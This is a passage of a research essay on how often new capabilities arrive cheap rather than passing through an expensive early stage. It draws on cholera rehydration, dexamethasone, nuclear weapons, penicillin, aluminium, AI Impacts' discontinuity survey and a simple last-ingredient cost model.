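Cholera kills by draining water and salt from the body through diarrhoea. *The History of Intravenous and Oral Rehydration and Maintenance Therapy of Cholera* (Nalin, 2022) reports that 40% to 60% or more of patients died in outbreaks from the 1830s until the mid-twentieth century. With modern treatment, fewer than 1% die.

Doctors first tried putting salt water into patients' veins in the early 1830s, but they didn't measure how much fluid a patient was losing and replace all of it. *The forgotten pandemic* dates properly measured intravenous treatment to 1959. It worked, but it was hard to supply. Staff had to sterilise each needle and tube separately, and few places could make sterile fluid in the quantities an epidemic required. *The frog skin that saved fifty million lives* (Sachar and Hirschhorn, 2019) adds that many places that needed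 the treatment had few people who knew how to give it.

Drinking the salt water would have avoided all of this, but a cholera patient's gut doesn't absorb plain salt water, and the drink makes the diarrhoea worse. In 1962 the biochemist Robert Crane showed that the gut takes up glucose and sodium together. Adding glucose to the drink therefore gets the salt into the body, and water follows the salt.

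People had come close to the recipe long before. In the 1830s William Stevens gave supposed cholera patients large amounts of salt and claimed miraculous cures. Nalin dismisses these claims, partly because critics found that the patients didn't have cholera. One of Stevens's mixtures sometimes included sugar, but he gave it as an enema, and the body probably can't absorb the salt that way during diarrhoea.

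Doctors still had to learn how to use the new recipe. Soon after Crane's discovery, doctors at one hospital gave cholera patients salt water with glucose, but they recorded neither the mixture nor the results. Nalin dates modern oral rehydration to 1967 and 1968 and stresses that doctors had to match what patients drank to what they were losing. Sachar and Hirschhorn likewise call the discovery about glucose necessary but insufficient. *Lessons from cholera & Vibrio cholerae* gives that discovery more of the credit. On either account, people already bought salt, sugar and clean water for other reasons, and lacked only the knowledge of how to use them as a treatment.

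The largest early test came in 1971, when refugees from the war in what is now Bangladesh crowded into Bangaon, in India. *Dr. Dilip Mahalanabis (1934-2022)* describes a camp of about 350,000 people with a cholera outbreak and far less intravenous fluid than the doctors needed. Mahalanabis, who led the medical team, switched to oral rehydration on a very large scale and let people with no medical training give it.

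By the usual figures, about 30% of cholera patients at Bangaon were dying before the change and fewer than 4% afterwards. This wasn't a randomized controlled trial, and the patients who came later may have been less ill or have arrived sooner. But it's hard to explain such a large difference by the mix of patients, especially since the treatment has a known mechanism and other doctors have since had similar results. Sachar and Hirschhorn estimate that oral rehydration has saved more than fifty million people, although many health services were slow to adopt it.

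Each litre of the drink was cheap, and it replaced a sterile drip and a trained person to run it. Whether oral rehydration skipped the expensive stage depends on how we define the capability. If the capability is keeping a cholera patient alive, oral rehydration ended an expensive stage rather than skipping it, because intravenous fluid came first, at a price most people with cholera couldn't afford. Oral rehydration then resembles Stockfish on an old home computer, a cheap method that arrived after an expensive one. This definition is stricter and probably better, because patients care about surviving, not about how the fluid gets in.

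The cheap oral treatment also didn't completely replace the expensive drip, because patients who have collapsed can't drink enough and need intravenous fluid first. In *The forgotten pandemic*, doctors stabilised patients with a drip before moving them to a separate ward for oral treatment.

### Dexamethasone for severe COVID-19 (2020)

Dexamethasone is a steroid that doctors have used since the 1960s to reduce inflammation. In severe COVID-19, the immune system can damage the lungs, so a drug that dampens the immune response might help the patient, but it might also help the virus. Before June 2020, many treatment guidelines advised against steroids, while some hospitals were giving them to as many as half of their COVID-19 patients.

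In the RECOVERY trial, run from the University of Oxford, Horby, Lim and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned 2,104 hospital patients to receive 6 milligrams of dexamethasone a day for up to ten days and 4,321 to receive only the usual care. Within 28 days, 22.9% of the dexamethasone group had died, compared with 25.7% of the others.

The benefit of dexamethasone depended on how ill the patients were. Among those on mechanical ventilators, the death rate fell from 41.4% to 29.3%. Among those receiving oxygen without a ventilator, it fell from 26.2% to 23.3%. Among patients who needed neither, 17.8% died on the drug and 14.0% without it, though that difference could be due to chance. The University of Oxford's *Low-cost dexamethasone reduces death by up to one third in hospitalised patients* (2020) reported one life saved for about every 8 patients treated on ventilators, or every 25 on oxygen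 alone.

Martin Landray, one of the trial's leaders, said dexamethasone costs about £5 per patient, Citi Newsroom reported. At that price, saving one life takes about £40 of the drug among patients on ventilators and £125 among those on oxygen alone.

Treatment with dexamethasone can also add hospital costs, because patients who survive may stay longer. *Potential health and economic impacts of dexamethasone treatment for patients with COVID-19* (Águas, Mahdi and colleagues, 2021) included that care and estimated a cost of £8,200 per life saved in the UK, with a range from £650 to £17,500, or £940 per year of life gained. Britain's National Health Service generally considers a treatment good value below £20,000 per year of life, which is about 21 times the estimate for dexamethasone. None of the other five cases allows such a direct comparison between *c* and *b*.

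Finding this out cost much more than a single dose. *Two years on* (2022), from UKRI, the UK's public research funder, reports that the trial's main grant was £2.1 million, enough to buy dexamethasone for 420,000 patients. The true cost was higher, because the trial used hospitals and staff that the health service was already paying for. According to Oxford Population Health, it also drew on one of several "hibernated" studies that the government had commissioned after the 2009 flu pandemic and kept ready for the next one.

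Under the test, all of this is development cost. By UKRI's figures, dexamethasone had saved 22,000 lives in the UK by March 2021, so the £2.1 million comes to about £95 per life saved. The same grant also paid for testing other drugs, including hydroxychloroquine, which was found to have no benefit.

Dexamethasone is an unusual case because the treatment was working before anyone knew it. Steroids must have saved some of the patients who received them in early 2020, but doctors couldn't have identified which ones. The drug reduced deaths by at most 12 percentage points, and a doctor who treats a few dozen patients can't distinguish an effect of that size from chance. The trial's organisers calculated that they needed about 6,000 patients to reliably detect a fall in deaths from 20% to 16%.

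This also helps explain why other trials gave less clear results. *Association of early dexamethasone therapy with mortality in critically Ill COVID-19 patients* notes that six other randomised trials of steroids found no difference in deaths, and that a combined analysis depended heavily on RECOVERY. *Repurposed pharmacological agents for the potential treatment of COVID-19* reports that in a Brazilian trial of 299 patients, those given dexamethasone spent more of the first 28 days alive and off a ventilator (6.6 days against 4.0), but the difference in deaths wasn't statistically significant. A trial of that size could easily miss a real effect on survival.

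Besides knowing that steroids help, doctors needed to know the dose and which patients to treat. *Higher dose corticosteroids in hospitalised COVID-19 patients requiring ventilatory support (RECOVERY)* reports that larger doses harmed patients who were short of oxygen but not receiving breathing support from a machine. The low dose is now part of usual care.

Doctors could act on this knowledge immediately. According to Wellcome's *RECOVERY*, the treatment became health service policy in Britain four hours after the announcement. An intensive care doctor who was working in Malawi recalled that people there realised they already had the drug. In September, the World Health Organization recommended steroids for severe cases.

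Dexamethasone clearly passes the test for a patient already in a hospital with oxygen. Águas and colleagues point out that nobody knows how well the drug works for a patient without oxygen. If a hospital has to buy oxygen equipment before it can use dexamethasone effectively, the unit cost should include part of the equipment's price, and the £5 figure is misleading.

### The six cases side by side

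Dexamethasone is the only one of the six with a money figure for both sides of the test. The verdicts on the other five are based mainly on what they were made of and how quickly people copied them.

| Invention | First shown to work | What one more copy took | Best alternative | Already on sale, and for what | First spread | Cheap from the start? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telescope | 1608, The Hague | Two lenses and a tube | A tower or a scout | Lenses, for spectacles | On sale in Paris within seven months | Probably, at low power |
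| Smallpox vaccination | 1796, England | A lancet and cowpox matter | Variolation, which killed 0.5–2% | Lancets, for variolation and other medical uses | General acceptance in Sweden after publication in 1798 | Yes, if safe immunity counts as new |
| Ether anaesthesia | 1846, Boston (privately in 1842) | A little ether and a reusable inhaler | Alcohol, opium or ice | Ether, as a medicine and for recreation | Cape Town within six months | Yes, leaving out the surgeon's fee |
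| X-ray imaging | 1895, Germany | A photographic plate and a share of a coil and tube | Touch, a probe or surgery | Coils and tubes, for physics; plates, for photography | Confirmed within a month of the announcement | Yes for laboratories, unclear for most doctors |
| Oral rehydration | 1967–68 | Salt, glucose and water | Sterile intravenous fluid | Salt and sugar, for food | Large-scale use in India in 1971 | Only if the earlier intravenous method is left out |
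| Dexamethasone for COVID-19 | 2020, UK | About £5 of the drug | Usual hospital care | Dexamethasone, for inflammation | UK policy within four hours | Yes, in hospitals with oxygen |

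## How often does a capability really arrive cheap?

To find out how often technologies arrive cheap, someone would have to list technologies without regard to cost and then look up what the first working version of each cost. Nobody appears to have done this. Researchers have instead counted sudden jumps in technological progress, which are not the same as capabilities skipping the expensive early stage.

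### The AI Impacts survey

The largest count of sudden advances in technology is AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which Katja Grace and her colleagues last updated substantially in 2020. They wanted to know whether artificial intelligence was likely to improve in one sudden leap, so they looked for such leaps, which they call discontinuities, in the history of other technologies.

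AI Impacts (2019) gathered about ninety suggested cases by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty, and searching Google Images for graphs with abrupt bends. The group has either not started or not finished examining about fifty of them. The survey covers 21 areas of technology and 38 trends within them, such as the height of the tallest building and the speed of a message across the Atlantic.

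The researchers measured each jump in years. Suppose a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year, and a new machine takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units is 100 years of progress at the old rate. Five of those years have already passed, so the jump is 95 years. The researchers recorded every jump of at least ten years and called those of at least a hundred years large.

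The measured size of a jump depends on the shape of the earlier trend. The steamship *Great Eastern* of 1858 weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. To estimate the earlier trend, researchers used Royal Navy warships as a stand-in for ships in general. If ships had been growing exponentially, the jump was equal to about 400 years of progress. But the warships seem to have followed a hyperbola, a curve that rises towards infinity as it nears a fixed date, and against that curve the jump is only 11 to 13 years. Because of cases like this, a researcher also judged whether each jump clearly departed from a well-established trend.

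Of the 38 trends, 20 had at least one jump of ten years or more, and 15 had at least one of a hundred years or more. Only 12 trends, or 32%, had a large jump that was also clear. On average, clear large jumps made up about 14% of the total progress in a trend.

Ten events caused all the clear large jumps. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, lists them:

- the Pyramid of Djoser
- the *Great Eastern*
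- the first transatlantic telegraph cable
- the second transatlantic telegraph cable
- the Paris Gun, which Germany used to shell Paris in the First World War
- the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic
- the George Washington Bridge
- nuclear weapons
- the intercontinental ballistic missile
- a superconductor from 1987

Few of these look cheap. The *Great Eastern* never filled its holds and lost money for years. The first transatlantic telegraph cable took 16 hours to send 98 words and failed after about a month. A buyer who wants a record badly enough can often pay for one, so a jump in performance may only reflect higher spending.

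### Which measures jump?

The researchers sorted their trends by what each one measured, and the groups differed a great deal.

| Type of measure | Trends | With a jump of 10+ years | With a jump of 100+ years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feature of a product, such as the size of a ship | 16 | 13 | 11 |
| A technical feature, such as the brightness of a light source | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| A rough measure of what a product is for, such as cotton cleaned per person per day | 6 | 2 | 0 |
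| All others | 8 | 1 | 1 |

One feature of a technology can improve sharply because the designer sacrifices others. The Paris Gun fired shells 25 miles into the air, when the previous record was about one mile, but it was inaccurate, carried a small payload and wore out its barrels quickly. Grace suggests that guns like this may have been feasible for some time before anyone thought one worth building. Such trades are less able to produce a jump in a measure that covers most of what the user wants.

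Six trends is a small sample, though. If large jumps were as common in measures of purpose as in the survey's trends overall (15 in 38), there would be about a 5% chance that none of the six had one. The difference is probably real, but it could also come from which trends people thought to suggest.

There is even less evidence on cost, because only three of the trends were attempts to measure value after subtracting cost. None of them had a jump, but Grace notes that they were especially hard to measure, so the researchers could easily have missed one. For example, the real price of books seems to have dropped sharply after the printing press, but it had dropped about as sharply not long before, when paper replaced parchment. With so little data, the researchers couldn't say that the drop after the printing press was unusual.

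AI Impacts' unfinished cases might change the answer. Its *Incomplete case studies of discontinuous progress* (2020) mentions that the bandwidth a dollar could buy in undersea cable apparently grew more than a thousandfold around 1880. If that figure is correct, it is a huge jump in a measure of cost.

A technology can also become affordable without a jump. The Haber process makes ammonia for fertiliser, and earlier methods were barely affordable. According to AI Impacts, the process used about 60% less energy than a method from eight years earlier. That improvement was ordinary compared with those before and after it, but it may have brought the cost below the break-even price. AI Impacts has since reopened the case because of a problem with the data.

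### Measures that start from zero

The survey also leaves out measures that begin at zero, which is where a skip would appear. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* gives the example of the number of Xootr scooters in the world. That number went from zero to one on the first day of production, which is infinitely many years of progress by the survey's method.

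A survey that measures jumps against earlier progress can sensibly ignore scooters, but it also can't measure any capability that skips the expensive stage, because there is no earlier progress to compare it with. Before Röntgen, for example, nobody could buy an X-ray picture at any price.

AI Impacts considers whether a new technology might "start high" on some measure. The first aeroplane, for instance, was already 40 feet wide, with no albatross-sized aeroplanes before it. The researchers doubt that this happens with measures that matter. They argue that an important new capability should also cause a jump in some broader measure on which people had already made progress.

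The argument is good, but it helps only if somebody has recorded the broader measure. Ether very likely caused a sudden fall in the pain of the average operation, but nobody was measuring that. None of the six inventions in the previous section belongs to the survey's 21 areas, so the survey doesn't show whether they caused jumps.

The history of Atlantic crossings suggests how a capability could skip the expensive early stage. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the fastest ocean liners a few years later. Planes got faster every year, but they couldn't set a record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. Alcock and Brown did this in 1919, crossing about four times as fast as the best liner. Grace thinks the record jumped because years of gradual improvement showed up in it all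 at once.

Cost could work the same way when there is an overhang, because the first buyer benefits from all the years in which the parts got cheaper.

### Sempere's fifty technologies

The AI Impacts researchers went looking for jumps, so they describe their figures as a loose upper bound on how common jumps are in similar trends. Nuño Sempere, a forecaster who had contributed to their work on ship sizes, tried to get a fairer sample. He took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list of histories and judged whether each technology had ever jumped suddenly, relying mainly on its Wikipedia entry.

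Sempere (2020), in *Added techprior database*, rated 12 of the 50 technologies (24%) as having a big jump, including printing, radar, aluminium and the transistor. He guessed that about a third of these would pass the stricter checks AI Impacts used, which would leave 4 in 50. He settled on a rate of roughly 10% for large, clear jumps over a technology's lifetime.

A researcher from the AI Impacts project thought a third might be too high, because the project's figure of 32% came from candidates that had already passed a first inspection. But eight of Sempere's technologies overlapped with areas the project had studied, and three of those eight had large, clear jumps, which suggested a higher rate. The researcher added that some entries, such as robotics, cover a whole field and count if there was a jump anywhere in it, so the rate for a single technology should be lower. Sempere checked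 this and found big jumps in 24% of the broad entries and 24% of the narrow ones. He also thought eight cases were too few to support a firm conclusion.

Another critic objected to the whole exercise, arguing that almost anything looks gradual on some graph, given enough hindsight and archives, and that it would be better to ask whether a change was sudden for the people it affected. For example, shipbuilders may have made gradual progress in building large ships that was nevertheless sudden for Tokugawa Japan. This is a serious problem for anyone counting jumps, but it matters less for skips, because the test for a skip compares two costs at one moment and doesn't need a trend.

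The database's most useful column for studying skips records whether the jump came at the beginning of the technology. Sempere answered yes for five of the 50: the bicycle, nuclear weapons, spaceflight, multitrack sound recording and the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), a method of copying DNA. The column doesn't cover cost, so the five include spaceflight, which was expensive.

The list also includes the telescope, which probably was cheap from the start, at least in its simple form, since it needed little more than two lenses and a tube. But Sempere recorded only a possible small jump for telescopes, which he tied to radio telescopes three centuries later. Counting jumps can therefore miss a technology that started cheap while including others that were extremely expensive.

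### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons are a famous example of a sudden jump. Over about a thousand years before them, the energy per kilogram of the best explosives rose from about half that of TNT to about twice. Fat Man, the bomb that destroyed much of Nagasaki in 1945, had about 4,500 times the energy per kilogram of TNT. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that this jump was equal to about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate.

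Grace (2015), in *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, attributes the jump to physics. Atomic nuclei typically store about a hundred thousand times more energy than chemical bonds do for the same mass. A chain reaction also needs a minimum amount of material, so it would have been hard to start with a feeble version and improve it. A reader replied that feeble versions are possible, citing a later American weapon with the force of only 10 tons of TNT.

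The jump is much less impressive in energy per dollar. Grace (2015), in *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, compared an early 200-kiloton weapon costing about $25 million with $21 million for the equivalent amount of TNT. That yield is ten times too high, since the first bombs yielded about 20 kilotons. AI Impacts later recalculated with the lower yield and in 2014 dollars. An additional bomb cost about $335 million, or $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, while a ton of TNT cost about $10,500.

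On these figures *c*/*b* is about 1.6, so nuclear weapons narrowly fail the test. Against ammonium nitrate, a cheaper explosive, they fail by a factor of three. But the figures are weak, and better data could easily move *c*/*b* below one. The $25 million comes from a conversation about the bomb's cost between an admiral and the pilot just before take-off. The price of TNT dates from around 1920 and leaves out the cost of the rest of a conventional bomb.

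How the cost of the plants is counted matters more. The $335 million figure is right for an additional bomb made in plants that already exist. Most of the money for the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that developed the bomb, went into building those plants and producing nuclear material. Dividing the project's whole cost among the nine bombs the US had built by the middle of 1946 gives about $111,000 per ton of TNT equivalent, more than ten times the price of TNT. Any other country would have had to build its own plants before it could make a bomb.

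Blast damage per dollar is a better measure for an air force than energy per dollar, because a single huge explosion wastes most of its force on whatever is closest. About 800 to 900 tons of TNT, spread out efficiently in smaller charges, would do as much blast damage as 20,000 tons in one place. The smaller amount would have cost about $9 million in 2014 dollars, so the atomic bomb cost nearly forty times as much for the same blast damage.

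Delivering the explosives also costs money. Grace points out that a nuclear weapon needs one plane while an equivalent load of small bombs needs many, and that planes and crews seem to cost far more than the bombs. General Arnold, who had commanded the US Army Air Forces, thought the saving was enormous. Time's *World War III Preview* reports his estimate that $200 million of atomic bombs could have done in one day everything the B-29 bombers of the Twentieth Air Force did to Japan. The strategist Brodie (1946) stressed speed instead, writing in *Implications for Military Policy* that TNT and incendiaries could destroy a city just as effectively but took much longer.

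So nuclear weapons were not cheap from the start as a source of explosive energy, though they may have come close. They may have been cheap from the start as a way to destroy a distant city quickly, for a country that already had the factories and the bombers.

Grace speculates that the US could have made the bombs far more cheaply, but kept paying extra to have them sooner until they were only about as good value as ordinary weapons. It pursued several methods of enriching uranium at once, which took around half the project's budget, and other countries' later programmes cost much less. If she is right, a technology that could have been cheap from the start may look expensive because its first buyer paid extra for speed.

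### Penicillin

Antibiotics were the first suggestion Caplan received when he asked for inventions that were great from the start. The AI Impacts researchers expected penicillin to bring a sudden improvement in the treatment of syphilis, one of its main early uses, but found none. American deaths from syphilis fell steeply around that time, but they fell fastest slightly before penicillin could have been widely used.

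Before penicillin, doctors already had an effective treatment for syphilis, nicknamed the "magic bullet". On a brief reading of the literature, Grace found that penicillin wasn't much more effective than the magic bullet when patients completed the course. But penicillin was far less unpleasant, so more patients probably completed it. Before the magic bullet became available in 1910, the usual treatment was mercury. From 1917, doctors also deliberately gave malaria to some patients whose syphilis had reached the brain.

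This history affects the break-even price. A syphilis patient who could get the older drug would have paid for penicillin mainly to avoid the older drug's side effects, while a patient dying of a bacterial infection that nothing else could cure would have paid almost anything.

Penicillin went through an expensive early stage because it was hard to produce. In the first serious trial on a patient, in February 1941, doctors in Oxford gave it to Albert Alexander, a policeman with a severe infection. He improved within days, but the researchers ran out, even though they were recovering the drug from his urine to reuse, and he died in March. They knew how to treat a second patient like him but would have had to grow mould for weeks to get enough of the drug.

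Penicillin therefore fails the test. It worked from the beginning, but at first almost nobody could get it at a reasonable price, and it became an ordinary medicine only after manufacturers learned to produce it in bulk. By contrast, chemists were already making plenty of ether when surgeons found a use for it.

### Aluminium after 1886

Aluminium comes closest to a sudden collapse in cost. Chemists first isolated the metal in the 1820s, but only in tiny amounts. Commercial production began in the 1850s, but the metal remained a luxury. In 1886 Charles Hall and Paul Héroult each found a way to extract it with an electric current. According to US Geological Survey figures in AI Impacts' list of incomplete cases, the price fell from $8 a pound in 1887 to $0.58 in 1895.

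In the fifteen years before that, the price had dropped by only about $1. At that pace, a fall from $8 to $0.58 would have taken about 110 years. By AI Impacts' method, this would be a large jump in cost, equal to about a century of progress, but the finished survey lists no jumps in cost. AI Impacts didn't count this one because other sources give different prices, in some cases by orders of magnitude.

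The price drop may not have been very sudden, even if the recorded prices are right. There are no records for most of the years between 1887 and 1895, and a steady decline of 28% a year would produce the same total drop. Transistor prices fell faster than that for decades.

Aluminium did not arrive cheap. People could buy it for about thirty years before the new process, but it was too expensive for ordinary use. The process ended that expensive stage, so aluminium seems to have skipped it only if the history starts in 1886. Sempere also rated aluminium as a big drop in price that did not come at the beginning.

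### High-temperature superconductors

A superconductor carries electricity with no resistance, but only when it is very cold. The first one, mercury, had to be within 4.2 degrees of absolute zero. Over the next 75 years, researchers found materials that worked at higher temperatures, but the standard theory seemed to rule out anything much above 30 degrees from absolute zero. In 1987, a ceramic called YBCO superconducted at more than 90 degrees above absolute zero, an advance that would have taken 140 years at the earlier rate.

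The temperature affects cost because it determines which coolant works. Earlier superconductors generally needed liquid helium. YBCO works in liquid nitrogen, which is far cheaper and which industry already produced in bulk for other purposes. A laboratory could make a small piece of YBCO by baking common chemicals in a furnace, then float a magnet above it at very little expense.

Few people need a floating magnet, however. Most uses of superconductors require long, flexible wire, and YBCO is brittle. Manufacturers eventually learned to deposit it in thin layers on metal tape, but the tape was expensive. Hospital scanners kept using older superconducting wire, which has to be cooled with liquid helium, and power companies mostly kept using ordinary metal cables.

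The superconductor YBCO was cheap from the start as a laboratory material, but not as a wire. The cost of cooling dropped almost overnight, but cooling was only part of the unit cost, and the cost of manufacturing the wire took its place.

### What rate can a forecaster use?

No published percentage measures how often a capability skips the expensive stage. AI Impacts' 32% and Sempere's 10% describe jumps, and not every jump is a skip. Of the four famous jumps above, penicillin and aluminium don't count as skips because of their cost, and the other two count only for some uses. AI Impacts also calculated that a trend has a clear large jump about once in a thousand years, but an annual rate doesn't fit skips, because a capability can skip the expensive stage only once, when it arrives.

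Sempere didn't choose the technologies on his list for being cheap, so it still allows a rough estimate. The telescope probably skipped the expensive early stage. The bicycle, multitrack recording and PCR began with a jump and might also have been cheap from the start, but that would need checking. This gives one to four of the 50 technologies, or 2% to 8%.

The true rate could well be outside that range. Nobody has checked the starting costs of the other technologies on the list, some of which may be skips that caused no visible jump. Wikipedia's editors also tend to write histories of machines and industries, while five of the six cheap cases in the previous section were medical. Someone forecasting a new treatment that uses an existing drug should start with a higher figure than someone forecasting a new kind of vehicle.

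A forecaster who knows nothing else about a technology might therefore start with about a 5% chance that it arrives cheap, though the right number could be several times higher or lower. The estimate should be higher if all but one of the technology's ingredients are already sold for other purposes, as was true of most of the cheap cases. Nobody knows how much higher, because nobody has counted the expensive technologies that also met this condition.

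## What decides whether a technology arrives cheap?

For most of the cheap inventions, people could already buy all but one of the ingredients, which were usually sold for some other purpose. The invention starts out cheap only if those ingredients are cheap by the time the last one arrives. The model below estimates roughly how long that wait has to be. It is an illustration with made-up prices, not a published result.

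### The last-ingredient model

A capability becomes available only when its last ingredient does, however plentiful the others are. Economists have built theories on a similar idea. *Kremer's O-ring theory of economic development* (Collins, 2013) explains that Michael Kremer named his 1993 theory after the O-ring, a minor part that failed in cold weather and destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, although the shuttle's thousands of other components were in order. *Intermediate Goods and Weak Links in the Theory of Economic Development* (Jones, 2010) uses such weak links to help explain why income per person is more than 50 times higher in the richest countries than in the poorest.

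The model needs four quantities:

- *B* is the largest budget anyone would commit to a working copy.
- *V* is the break-even price for ordinary users.
- *h* is the number of years the other ingredients take to halve in cost.
- *d* is the delay, in years, between the date the other ingredients first fit within *B* and the date the last ingredient arrives.

When the delay begins, the other ingredients cost *B*. After *d* years their cost has halved *d*/*h* times. If the last ingredient adds almost nothing to the cost of each copy, the first working version costs

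*B* × 2<sup>−*d*/*h*</sup>

The technology skips the expensive stage if this is no more than *V*, which means that

*d* ≥ *h* × log<sub>2</sub>(*B*/*V*)

Suppose a government would pay $1 billion for a new capability, an ordinary user would pay $1 million, and the other ingredients halve in cost every two years. With no delay, the first version costs $1 billion. A 10-year delay reduces that to about $31 million, and a 20-year delay reduces it to just under $1 million, so ordinary users can afford it from the start.

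If the knowledge is complete before the hardware fits within the budget, the hardware is the last ingredient. The first version again costs $1 billion, because the keenest buyer gets it as soon as they can pay. *Two Kinds of Technology Change* explains the printing press as an invention that was waiting for a change in prices. Such inventions should therefore start out expensive.

Each year of delay takes a year off the expensive stage, but it doesn't necessarily make ordinary users wait longer. In the example, they can afford the capability in year 20 whether the last ingredient arrives in year 0, year 10 or year 20, so only richer buyers lose out. If the last ingredient arrives in year 25, the first version costs about $170,000 and everyone has waited five years longer than the hardware required. This assumes that the other ingredients get cheaper at the same pace either way. If early buyers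 would have helped to bring the cost down, a delay makes ordinary users wait longer too.

The required delay depends heavily on *h*. The table uses Farmer and Lafond's figures for how fast transistors, solar panels and milk got cheaper.

| Yearly fall in the cost of the other ingredients | Delay needed if *B* is 10 times *V* | Delay needed if *B* is 1,000 times *V* |
|---|---|---|
| 40%, like transistors | 5 years | 14 years |
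| 10%, like solar panels | 22 years | 66 years |
| 2%, like milk | 110 years | 340 years |

Most of the older cheap inventions didn't depend on a rapid fall in cost. Ether had been cheap enough to drink for fun long before surgeons used it, and ordinary people were already buying spectacle lenses. Whether a technology arrives cheap depends on what its other ingredients cost when the last one becomes available, and they may have been cheap for generations.

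### How long are the delays?

In *Ideas Behind Their Time* (Marginal Revolution, 2010), the economist Alex Tabarrok asked which ideas people could have had much earlier than they did. One of his examples was experimental economics, which tests theories by watching how people trade under controlled conditions. Adam Smith could have invented it in the eighteenth century, but it didn't take off until the 1960s.

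Such cases seem to be rare. Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026) describes a much larger search, in which Brian Potter used the AI model Claude to assess whether many inventions could have come earlier and found that most could not. Powered flight, for example, needed an engine light for its power. Such engines appeared around 1880, which made flight feasible by the late 1880s, and the Wright brothers flew in 1903. The most delayed inventions included the stethoscope, general anaesthesia and reinforced concrete.

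A delay of about 15 years, as with the aeroplane, isn't long enough for most ingredients to become much cheaper. Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of technology on his site The Roots of Progress, says in *Epistemic standards for “Why did it take so long to invent X?”* that a gap of a decade or more between a key enabling technology and a product on sale shouldn't surprise anyone. If the enabler is a scientific discovery, he would expect up to two or three decades. In thirty years, something like transistors can become more than a thousand times cheaper, but something like solar panels would become only about 24 times cheaper. A capability that needs other kinds of ingredients will therefore usually arrive cheap only if they were cheap to begin with.

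Valuable inventions also tend to have shorter delays, because more people are looking for the missing piece. Crawford makes this point in The Roots of Progress' *When should we be surprised that an invention took “so long”?*, where he is not surprised by the long wait for wheeled suitcases because the market for them was small. *Foom and doom 1 brain in a box in a basement*, an essay about sudden progress in AI, accepts that very profitable breakthroughs rarely come many years late. Its exceptions are wheeled suitcases, a new shape of baseball bat, Bitcoin and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions. A skip is therefore less likely for a capability that somebody badly wants, both because its large *B* means a skip requires a longer delay and because the actual delay will probably be shorter.

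Anaesthesia doesn't fit this pattern. Almost everyone who faced surgery would have wanted it, but few people were looking for something they thought impossible.

Some delays can seem longer than they were because we overlook a technology the invention depended on. Crawford was puzzled that navies didn't use flag-based messaging until the late 1700s, since flags are simple and the military need was obvious. He later learned that sailors needed telescopes on board to make out the flags on distant ships, so the true delay was much shorter.

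Capabilities that need many ingredients are more likely to be missing one. *Serendipity and strategy in rapid innovation* (Fink, Reeves and colleagues, 2016) studied this using 56,498 recipes made from 381 ingredients. A kitchen with a third of the ingredients could make only 597 of the recipes, or about 1%. It could make about a third of the one-ingredient recipes, about a ninth of the two-ingredient recipes, and so on. Complicated products therefore tend to take longest to become possible, which gives their early ingredients more time to become cheap. But needing more ingredients also adds to their cost, and the recipe model leaves out prices.

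### Which capabilities can skip?

The arithmetic applies when the last ingredient costs almost nothing per copy. Knowledge fits this condition best, because a doctor who reads about a treatment in a letter can use it without paying for the discovery again. A new material or machine usually doesn't meet it, because its makers have no experience and no large factory. In the $1 billion example, if the last ingredient is a crystal that costs $5 million to grow, the first version costs more than $5 million no matter how long it is delayed. Some knowledge is also expensive to copy, such as a skill that takes ten years to learn.

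Unless the other ingredients have buyers who want them for something else, *h* may be so long that the cost hardly falls during the delay. The capability also has to work without a special plant, because the first few customers would have to cover the cost of building one.

Every important ingredient has to meet these conditions. Suppose $990 million of the original $1 billion pays for computers whose price halves every two years, and $10 million pays for skilled labour whose price stays the same. After 20 years the computers cost less than $1 million, but the total is still about $11 million. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, reach a similar conclusion about whole economies. They estimate that since 1950 the productivity of machines at individual tasks has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than that of people. The slowly improving human tasks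 still hold back total output.

The table compares the six cheap cases with two that started out expensive: penicillin and the electronic computer.

| Invention | Last ingredient | Who already wanted the rest | Special plant? | Cheap from the start? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telescope | Knowing how to combine the lenses | People with poor eyesight | No | Probably, at low power |
| Smallpox vaccination | Knowing that cowpox protects people | Doctors used lancets; nobody sold cowpox | No | Yes, if safe immunity counts as new |
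| Ether anaesthesia | Knowing that a safe dose stops pain | Doctors and partygoers | No | Yes, leaving out the surgeon's fee |
| X-ray imaging | Knowing that the tubes give off X-rays | Physicists and photographers | No | Yes for laboratories |
| Oral rehydration | Knowing what to mix and how much to give | Cooks | No | Only if intravenous treatment is left out |
| Dexamethasone for COVID-19 | Knowing which patients it helps | Doctors treating inflammation | No | Yes, in hospitals with oxygen |
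| Penicillin | A way to produce enough of the drug | Almost nobody | Yes | No |
| Electronic computer | Possibly the design | Radio makers bought the tubes | No | No, for most users |

The six cheap cases mostly fit the conditions, but this is weak support because the conditions came from those cases. Vaccination is a partial exception. Nobody was producing cowpox matter for other buyers, but each patient's sore could supply the next patient, so vaccination didn't need a factory.

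More than a decade passed between Alexander Fleming's discovery of penicillin and the Oxford team's drug, but the delay did not make the drug cheaper. Hardly anyone else wanted large amounts of the mould, so nobody had learned to grow it cheaply. MIT Technology Review reports that the Oxford researchers produced only enough to treat six patients before they went to the United States for help. Manufacturers at that stage grew the mould on the surface of a liquid, which took thousands of glass flasks or milk bottles a day.

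American researchers learned to grow the penicillin mould throughout the liquid in deep tanks instead. They also searched the world for a more productive strain. USDA's *Penicillin opening the era of antibiotics* reports that they found the best one on a mouldy cantaloupe from a market in Peoria, Illinois, where their laboratory was. According to NDHI's *Medical Innovation*, American output rose from 21 billion units in 1943 to more than 6.8 trillion in 1945. The price of 100,000 units fell from $20 in 1943 to less than ten cents in 1949, halving about every nine months, but this rapid fall came only after people had started making penicillin.

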